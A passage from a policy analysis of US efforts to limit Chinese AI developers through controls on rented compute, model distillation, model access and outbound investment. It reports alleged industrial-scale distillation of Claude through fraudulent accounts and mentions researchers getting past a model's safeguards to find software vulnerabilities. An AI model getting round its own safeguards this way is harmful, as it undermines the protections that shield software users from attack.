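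### Can the bureau do this without Congress?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the bureau power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. It is doubtful that renting out a chip counts as any of these, and the bureau itself used to say it did not. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one.

The House of Representatives passed that bill on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. That would settle whether the bureau has the authority, and it could close the gap for data centres in the United States. According to Mondaq, the senators behind the Senate version are Republicans David McCormick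 and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill still needed a Senate vote and the president's signature when the November rule came out. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bureau can probably refuse a licence for new chips that will serve Chinese tenants, because it has long attached conditions to exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. The claim that chips already in Malaysia undergo a "transfer" when their owner signs a new customer has a weaker legal basis, since the same company keeps them in the same building. The 90-day requirement for existing data centres relies most on that claim. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as extending export controls to services that companies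 provide with controlled items.

The Export Control Reform Act makes the rule hard to challenge in court because it exempts the bureau's actions from the usual judicial review of agency rules. A challenger would have to argue that the bureau had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Many foreign operators may also prefer not to sue the agency that decides whether they can buy more chips. The rule is already in force, but companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may revise it in response.

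### The first weeks

Lenders reacted before any public test of the rule. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that banks and funds had slowed or paused finance for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though Bloomberg reported no cancellations. The rule does not mention banks, but a data centre that may lose its main tenant in February is risky to lend to, so the rule can hold back new sites even while its legal basis is in doubt.

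Official enforcement is harder to judge this early because the 90-day period is still running. On 23 November the bureau added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to a list of notices on the same page as PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). The timing and the countries fit a crackdown on diversion, but the summary of the notice does not link the companies to AI chips or rented compute.

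ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department is eager to enforce a rule that others wrote, and it notes that a week after the rule appeared, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Huang. In its model, China's frontier compute falls behind by a little more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops. The six months in ChinaTalk's headline correspond to stopping roughly half of the rented compute. Generous licensing, a broad exemption for recommender systems, or intermediaries that hide their Chinese customers could each bring the share stopped well below half. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, suggests that hidden customers are a real possibility.

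### The case for leaving the cloud open

One argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that data centre operators can monitor them. An operator knows how many chips a tenant uses and who pays the bill, and it can cut off the tenant's access within minutes. The US government cannot monitor or shut off a smuggled server in Inner Mongolia. If the rule drives developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States will know less about what they are building.

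In practice, though, the United States saw little of what happened in Johor. The operators there had no general duty to report on their tenants, and the American government learned much of what it knows from journalists and satellite images. Monitoring also has limited value if nobody acts on it, since a tenant can train a model, download it and leave. The argument is a better case for licensing some rentals, on condition that the operator reports how the customer uses the chips, than for having no rule. The November rule would allow such licenses.

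Another argument concerns when to cut off access. A rival that depends on rented chips is vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, which would hurt most in a crisis, when it had no time to prepare. But the United States can surprise the rival only once, because afterwards the rival will treat foreign data centres as unreliable and invest in its own. On this view, Washington gave up a strong threat in November 2026 in exchange for a few months' delay.

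The argument for keeping the threat in reserve is strong if the United States wants to deter Beijing or bargain with it. It is weaker if the aim is delay, because a later cut-off cannot take back the models that Chinese companies have trained in the meantime. A cut-off was also becoming less of a surprise, since the House had voted for the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier and Beijing was already pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Case-by-case licensing does preserve some leverage, since the bureau can allow certain rentals and later withdraw permission, though tenants will now plan for that.

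The commercial argument is that money spent on Nvidia chips in Malaysia will go to Huawei instead. There is already some evidence of this. Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers (carried in The Straits Times as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. The American Action Forum warned, before the November rule, that legislation to restrict remote access would probably also limit innovation and AI development in the United States.

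The budget identity suggests that this will help Chinese chipmakers less in 2027 than the sums imply. They already cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so extra orders will raise prices before they raise output. In later years the revenue could pay for more factories, which is a real drawback of the rule if the chipmakers can get the machines they need. Nvidia's own loss is probably small for now, because advanced chips are scarce and it can sell other customers the chips that would have been used in Johor.

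Reuters' sources also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one of them expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If they are right, some of the money that would have rented Nvidia chips abroad will not go to Huawei either, because the companies will have too few chips to spend it on.

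## Can foreign models make up for missing chips?

Foreign models can make up for some missing chips, mainly in the later stages of training. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the trial and error that went into producing them, but it still needs chips to build the underlying model and run it for customers. US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of copying American models this way on an industrial scale. The Chinese government denies it, and most of the companies have not responded.

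### Three ways to use another developer's model

Engineers can use a foreign model as a tool to write code, find bugs or plan experiments, with the model running on the provider's chips. This is like hiring more staff, so its value to a developer short of chips depends on how far extra research labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

The value of access to foreign models also depends on the best alternative. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the evaluator Arena's comparison of text models. A Chinese developer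 who loses access to foreign tools therefore loses only the difference between the two countries' best models.

Distillation goes further, because the developer keeps what it learns after its access ends.

The third way is to build on open-weight models and published methods. DeepSeek, for example, used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models that started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). A developer that starts from Llama benefits from computation already done on Meta's chips. Training the largest Llama 3.1 would take a cluster at the November rule's threshold about four years, but anyone can download the trained model. Foreign open-weight models matter less to Chinese developers than they used to, because Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models.

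### What distillation saves

Without help from a stronger model, a developer can train a model on hard problems by having the model attempt each one many times, grading the attempts and reinforcing the good ones. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, most of the computing power goes into failed attempts. A stronger model can supply a good answer straight away, often with the steps that lead to it. It can also write new practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts.

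For its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and another copy by large-scale trial and error. The first copy solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the second solved 47 percent. Both R1 and Qwen are Chinese, but training on examples from another model works the same way across borders.

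Training on a foreign model's answers takes little compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the total was 80 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 28.5 trillion used to train GLM-5. A cluster at the November rule's threshold could train a model like GLM-5 on all 80 billion in under a day.

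Distillation requires a student model that is already capable, and that capability comes from training on the other 28 trillion tokens. The student also learns little from imitation alone about problems the teacher cannot solve. DeepSeek's paper concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more trial and error.

Distillation also does not provide the chips needed to serve customers. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Moonshot had to suspend new registrations within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power.

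Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a company's models without permission.

### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed allegations on 23 February. It said the three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service.

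| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Some of the stated grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

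In DeepSeek's R1 experiment, 800,000 examples made a large difference to Qwen. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax far outnumber those examples, while the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek number less than a fifth as many. The comparison is rough, since some exchanges may be much more useful than others.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless. Kratsios also conceded in his memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance, though they can look comparable on selected tests.

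Kratsios made a more specific charge on 22 July, six days after K3 came out. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that he said the government had information showing Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. If both charges are true, K3 depended on American chips as well as an American model.

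In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a warning about industrial-scale distillation of AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

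Two days later Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It counted nearly 300,000 such requests over ten days. If so, Moonshot was using Anthropic's chips as well as its model's abilities, because Anthropic's hardware was serving Moonshot's customers. But 30,000 requests a day is probably a small part of a popular chatbot's traffic. Anthropic made similar allegations about DeepSeek.

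Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, a spokesperson said the American charges lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. US companies do build on Chinese models. The American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged basing a product on one of Moonshot's open-weight models, though that is not distillation.

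### Why proof is difficult

A provider can see what a customer asks but not how the customer uses the answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like looking for "needles in an enormous haystack". Proving that the answers were used to train a particular model would normally require the developer's training data or testimony from its staff.

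The finished model provides weaker evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public web. The finding also doesn't show which Claude model the text came from.

This matters for the July charge because Fable was so new. Anthropic released it on 9 June and withdrew it from 12 June to 1 July, so it had been on general release for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared on 16 July. The Commerce Ministry pointed to such short intervals as evidence against distillation. They make it very unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training, but developers can quickly add new data in the final stages. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half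 its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the dispute. Still, its account data and similar charges from OpenAI and US agencies make a fairly strong case that large-scale collection took place. The public evidence about how much the collection helped is much weaker.

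### How much of China's progress does this explain?

Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies make a stronger claim with the phrase "critical core". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions over distillation, but it noted in spring 2026 that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. A bill before the House would require the government to investigate this. The administration has considered sanctions but backed off, at least for a time.

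K3's uneven results fit the view that distillation transfers some skills better than others. K3 beat Fable in Arena's front-end coding tests. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it achieved the most serious kind of success on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes these figures from a joint British and American government assessment. But Fable's safeguards block many cybersecurity requests, so a model trained on its outputs would have had little to copy there. Moonshot may also have put more of its own effort into coding.

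Distillation probably explains how quickly Chinese developers catch up after an American release better than it explains how they became able to catch up. They first had to train large base models, which required chips. The effect of distillation would be easier to measure if American providers effectively closed off access to their models while the supply of chips stayed the same. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, Chinese models should then fall further behind, especially in coding and tool use.

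Providers have started trying to limit distillation. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable passes some requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, so developers who send those requests get answers from a weaker model.

### The June 2026 licence letter

The US government has once gone further and controlled finished models. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department letter required a licence before any foreign person could receive Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered every country and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

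The letter was a response to a cybersecurity concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own rules already barred Chinese developers, so most of the people who lost lawful access were outside China.

The legal basis was new. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown points out that the letter also departed from the department's earlier advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

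The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

A government can close this channel far faster than it can stop the chip trade, but it cannot easily close it only to foreigners. A chip exporter has relatively few large customers and can investigate their ownership before shipping, whereas Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An American company with an account may also employ Canadians, so a control based on nationality would require identity checks on every user, including the staff of business customers. The exemption of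 26 June suggests that approving named organisations would be more practical, but a provider limited to these would lose most of its market.

Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot alone had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If its allegations are right, its ban on Chinese customers had been much less complete than the shutdown. Closing two models also did not remove the ability that worried the government. Anthropic found that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

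The shutdown also gave other countries a reason to use models that Washington cannot switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that it showed that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An open-weight model is a set of files, and whoever downloads them has a complete copy. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The copy runs without the developer's servers, so a government can't disable it by ordering them shut down. It can ban hosting or further distribution, but a ban does not delete the copies people already have, including those abroad.

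US rules have concentrated on closed models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but it left out open-weight models. The US government could restrict future American open-weight releases, but it has no comparable power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights in China.

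Developers still need chips to run open-weight models. Just holding K3 in working memory at 4 bits per parameter takes ten H200s, and serving many customers takes far more. A sanctioned developer that downloads K3 avoids the cost of training it, but the chips it can obtain still limit how many people it can serve and how much further it can train the model.

Open weights also make controls on access to American models harder to target. According to an analysis of China's AI industry cited by Just Security, a few developers extract capabilities from American models, and others then adopt those capabilities through open-weight releases and published techniques. If so, barring five of the six companies named in September would achieve little if the sixth kept its access and continued to publish its models.

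## Can a sanctioned developer be cut off from investors?

The United States can stop its own investors from backing a Chinese AI developer, but it can't stop investors in China. Its current rules also let Americans buy a developer's shares once they trade on a stock exchange. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet it raised nearly $10 billion from investors in the first nine months of 2026. DeepSeek raised more than twice as much between June and October, from Chinese investors.

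### Whom the rules bind

The US outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and bind only "US persons". According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), these are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, organisations formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American partner at a Beijing venture fund therefore may not knowingly direct the fund into a deal that the rules would forbid a US person to make.

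US investors must also keep the foreign companies they control from making prohibited investments. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that control means holding more than half the votes, or acting as the company's general partner or investment adviser.

Non-US investors, such as a Gulf sovereign fund or a Canadian pension fund, can buy a stake in a Chinese developer, provided no US person controls the buyer or directs the deal. Kommersant's *Китайская Z.AI привлекла $5 млрд от продажи акций и конвертируемых облигаций* (2026) reports that South Korean retail investors bought $507 million of Hong Kong-listed shares in under eight weeks in early 2026, and links the buying to interest in Chinese AI.

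Investors decide for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, require them to report it or do neither, and they risk a penalty if they get it wrong. The Treasury does not screen deals one by one, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024). Its first penalty was $200,000, for failing to report an AI investment of about $92,000 made through a fund. In the programme's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 reports on chips and AI together, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

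### What Americans may still buy

According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), the current rules ban American investment in Chinese developers of AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. For certain other uses, or a lower amount of computing power, the investor only has to notify the Treasury. The rules do not affect investment in other AI companies.

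The rules cover share purchases, joint ventures, new subsidiaries and loans that give the lender rights like a shareholder's, but not ordinary bank loans.

The most important exception is for publicly traded securities. The Treasury clarified its scope in December 2025, and Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) summarizes the guidance. Americans may buy new shares from a listed company if those shares are interchangeable with the ones already trading. They may buy bonds that convert into listed shares. They may also agree to buy shares before a company's first listing, as long as the shares are trading when they acquire them. In each case the money can go straight to the developer, so the exception covers more than trading among existing shareholders.

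The buyer must not get more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. A right to nominate directors is acceptable if similar shareholders have it, but a right to appoint one is not.

ICI (2025), the trade association of US investment funds, told the Treasury that the exception for listed shares was key to a workable programme. Mutual funds hold thousands of securities, and many follow an index they do not choose. But the exception weakens the rules most where the sums are largest, because a developer that has outgrown venture capital will usually list its shares. According to the law firm McDermott, a 2025 presidential memorandum raised the possibility of restricting listed shares too, including those bought by pension funds and university endowments.

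### What the COINS Act changes

The rules began as an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, gave them a statutory basis on 18 December 2025. The Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations, and the old ones remain in force until the new ones take effect. The Act expires after seven years.

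The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The proposal goes further than the act requires:

| | Rules since January 2025 | COINS Act | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Maduro | Drops Venezuela |
| Sectors | Chips, quantum technology, AI | Adds hypersonic systems, and names supercomputing separately | Adds biotechnology |
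| AI developers | Ban, notification or neither | Leaves the choice to the Treasury | Ban, whatever the model |
| Who counts as Chinese | Includes companies at least 50 percent owned by Chinese entities | Adds companies under Chinese "direction or control" | Includes both |
| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The new countries matter little in practice because other sanctions already keep Americans from doing much business with them. HSF Kramer notes that those sanctions generally prohibit new investment in Russia.

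The ownership tests matter more for a developer that tries to look non-Chinese. Under the 50 percent test, a Singapore company half-owned by a Chinese one counts as Chinese. The founders could sell shares until the Chinese stake fell to 49 percent, but the direction-or-control test could still cover the company if the Chinese owner kept running it. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) notes that the act leaves the Treasury to define "direction" and "control". Under the proposal, a company's main place of business would also count, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). A developer with a registered office in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing could therefore count as Chinese whoever owned it.

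The largest change for AI is the flat ban, which would cover any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents, so the term is not limited to unusually capable models. The definition includes robots, self-driving cars and products built on another company's model. The Treasury says it is dropping the old distinctions because no measure reliably identifies an advanced model any more and military uses have become harder to separate from civilian ones.

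Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026) concludes that the proposal would in effect ban US investment in most Chinese AI companies. That is true of private deals, but National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) confirms that the exception for public securities would stay. The proposal would also make stock market listings easier by letting American banks briefly hold a company's shares while bringing it to market. Under the current rules, doing this before trading starts counts as a covered investment.

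Violators could face a civil penalty of about $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and the Treasury could force them to sell the investment. These penalties probably deter American funds well enough. The rules' weakness as a containment tool is that a lot of money falls outside them.

### What Z.ai's accounts show

Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, has published unusually detailed accounts for a sanctioned developer. Its revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, only 23 percent of the 3,180 million yuan it spent on research and development, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its previous legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

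That figure leaves out the cost of serving customers. After that cost, the company had a gross profit of 297 million yuan, enough to cover 9 percent of its R&D spending.

Investors and banks paid for most of the rest. The company lost 3.8 billion yuan on its operations, yet it ended the year with almost exactly as much cash as it started with, about 2.3 billion. Its balance sheet implies that investors put in up to 2.5 billion yuan of new money, and its bank loans grew by more than 500 million. It also had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit, seven times its annual revenue. Banks evidently remained willing to lend to it even though it was on the Entity List for almost all of 2025.

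Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, while R&D spending rose by a third to 2.1 billion. Revenue equaled 45 percent of R&D spending, but gross profit covered only 12 percent of it. Most of the growth came from selling access to models over the internet, which uses a lot of computing power, and the company's gross margin fell from 50 to 26 percent.

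Z.ai's latest sales figures are better. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a whole year, had reached $1.6 billion (almost 11 billion yuan) by the end of August. At the half-year's gross margin, that revenue would yield about 2.8 billion yuan of gross profit, two thirds of what the company now spends on R&D in a year. If those sales last, Z.ai will depend on investors much less than it did in 2025, though it would still need their money to expand. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect the company to make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard (2026).

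The accounts also show that Z.ai mostly leased computing equipment in 2024, which counted as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, so its capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan to 75 million even as its computing needs grew. The company attributes the change to flexibility and does not mention the Entity List. But renting suits a company on that list, because only its supplier has to obtain the chips. Money is useful to such a developer only if another company, in China or abroad, can still get chips and rent them out.

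### Twenty years of research money in nine months

Z.ai raised HK$5 billion when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a year after the US government put it on the Entity List. In July the company sold another 19.78 million shares for HK$31.4 billion (Knowledge Atlas Technology, *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*, 2026), raising six times as much as in January from less than half as many shares. The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more shares than were on offer.

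HK$31.4 billion is about 27 billion yuan at August's exchange rate, which would fund 8.5 years of R&D at the 2025 level, or a little over six years at the pace of early 2026.

In September the company raised a further $5 billion, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). About $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds. It also plans to raise 15 billion yuan by listing in Shanghai, and 12 billion of that would go to foundation models, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) announced on 7 July that it had completed the pre-listing tutoring that Chinese regulators require.

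| Source of money | Billion yuan | Years of R&D at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unused bank credit, end of 2025 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Share placement, July 2026 | 27 | 8.5 |
| Shares and convertible bonds, September 2026 | 34 | 10.6 |
| Shanghai listing, planned | 15 | 4.7 |

The three Hong Kong fundraisings would cover about 20 years of R&D at the 2025 level, but the money will run out much sooner because the company raised it to increase spending. It had used over 93 percent of the January proceeds by the end of June and expects to use up the July proceeds by the end of 2027. The filing lists computing among the main uses, including cloud services and repaying loans for them.

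The filing for the July sale states that Z.ai offered shares to investors including "qualified institutional buyers" in the United States, meaning large professional investors. The new shares carried the same rights as those already trading, so they appear to fit the exception the Treasury had clarified in December. September's mix of new shares and convertible bonds matches two examples in the same guidance. One part of the US government had therefore barred Z.ai from receiving American chips without a licence, while another allowed American funds to give it money to rent them. The filing does not disclose how much Americans bought.

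Investors can provide a lot of money, but not reliably. Z.ai's shares sold for HK$1,588 in July and HK$714 in September. Raising July's sum at the September price would have taken 44 million shares instead of under 20 million. Some of the fall came from competition with other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which released a cheap model in September. The bonds are also a risk because they fall due in September 2027, and holders will have little reason to convert them into shares unless the share price is above HK$892.50. If they don't convert, Z.ai will have to repay about 20 billion yuan.

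### DeepSeek and the money inside China

DeepSeek relied for years on profits from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and built V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, without outside investors. It then raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 and about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in October. Its backers in these rounds were Chinese and included a state fund. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* lists the battery maker CATL and Tencent among the largest investors in October. DeepSeek raised its target for that round from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion, and then to 100 billion.

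The US rules have no effect on a deal like this. DeepSeek is a private company, so an American fund could not have relied on the exception for listed shares, but DeepSeek evidently didn't need an American fund. It is now preparing to list, and if it does, Americans will be able to buy its shares even under the Treasury's proposal.

State money makes this source even harder to exhaust. Private investors stop investing when they no longer expect a return, but a state fund may accept losses to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. China's third state chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, more than 100 times what Z.ai spent on R&D in 2025. The fund is for the chip industry, so the comparison shows only how much Beijing can spend on a technology it makes a priority. The state can also direct private savings towards developers. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry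 AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Shanghai exchange moved in June to support listings by "high-quality" AI companies that have little revenue so far.

Beijing also limits foreign investors. Since 2021, foreigners have needed a security review before taking control of a Chinese company in important areas of information technology. Companies that sell shares abroad must also file reports with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, though Z.ai's report on its July placement was due only after the sale. Like Washington, Beijing objects most to foreigners who would gain influence over a developer, and both governments have let foreigners buy small stakes on the stock market.

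### Was American capital ever the limit?

A lack of American capital does not seem to have been the main limit on the leading Chinese developers in 2026. They could raise more money than the available computing power let them use.

DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend chips, half of this year's expected output of that model, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At an assumed $20,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, which the October round alone would cover more than four times over. DeepSeek could not easily spend the rest on smuggled chips. At October's price in mainland China, $15 billion would buy about 134,000 H200s, equal to a fifth of the median estimate of everything smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. Buying that many at once would push the price up further.

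Z.ai describes a similar position in its annual results, reporting that it has been short of computing power since February 2026 and that demand for its models exceeded what it could serve even after it raised the price of access by 83 percent. According to Ekonomim, the company acknowledged in August that shortages at busy times had affected the quality of its service. It had raised HK$31.4 billion the month before. Its cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips has eased the shortage but not ended it.

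There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. First, Z.ai raised its money while Americans could still invest, so its success does not show what would happen if they all withdrew. DeepSeek's rounds are better evidence because it raised them without American investors. Second, the conclusion depends on the chip controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times, several times DeepSeek's total. If Washington allowed unlimited chip sales, losing American investors would leave Chinese developers with less computing power. Investment rules, which the chip controls make nearly redundant, would then matter more.

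A small start-up with no revenue, rich parent company or famous model, by contrast, cannot list in Hong Kong or turn down offers from investors. The low number of reports to the Treasury, fewer than five a month, may mean that the rules have discouraged Americans from backing such companies. But American funds may already have lost interest in China, or may not have had to report most of their deals.

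### What blocking sanctions would add

Blocking sanctions would close the gap for listed shares by barring American funds from buying the developer's new shares or convertible bonds, and American banks from helping to sell them.

Sanctions would also threaten a Chinese developer's funding from foreign investors who aren't American. Z.ai's September bonds are denominated in yuan but settled in US dollars, and large dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which would have to block them. International banks in Hong Kong need access to dollars for the rest of their business, and most would probably drop a sanctioned client to keep that access. A South Korean investor might not be able to find a broker willing to handle the developer's shares. Some of the developer's savings would be at risk too. According to Z.ai's accounts, most of its foreign-currency assets are cash in US dollars,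 which the Treasury could freeze wherever it came under US jurisdiction.

This would seriously hurt Z.ai, which did all three of its big 2026 fundraisings in Hong Kong. Some of the buyers there may have been mainland Chinese investors who would have kept buying, but the company would no longer have had the international market to set a price.

Sanctions on Z.ai would do much less to its funding from inside China. Its bank loans are mostly in yuan and unsecured, and Chinese banks with little foreign business could keep lending. The planned Shanghai listing would replace about half of what it raised in July. State funds could buy more of its shares if private investors hesitated.

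DeepSeek's money would be harder still to reach, because it came from Chinese investors and the company could keep it in yuan. To cut it off, the Treasury would have to sanction the investors or threaten the banks that serve them. Tencent and CATL do business around the world and have far more to lose than a small state bank, while a state fund that invests only in China has almost nothing abroad to lose. But sanctioning Tencent or CATL would also hurt their foreign customers and shareholders, including American ones, and could provoke retaliation.

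The timing of the sanctions would also matter, because a developer that has already raised enough money for several years of R&D and converted it into yuan can continue for some time after foreign investors leave. If sanctions had been imposed before January 2026, Z.ai would have had 2.3 billion yuan in cash, less than it spent on R&D in a year. By late September it had raised nearly 30 times that amount.

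### Expertise and contacts

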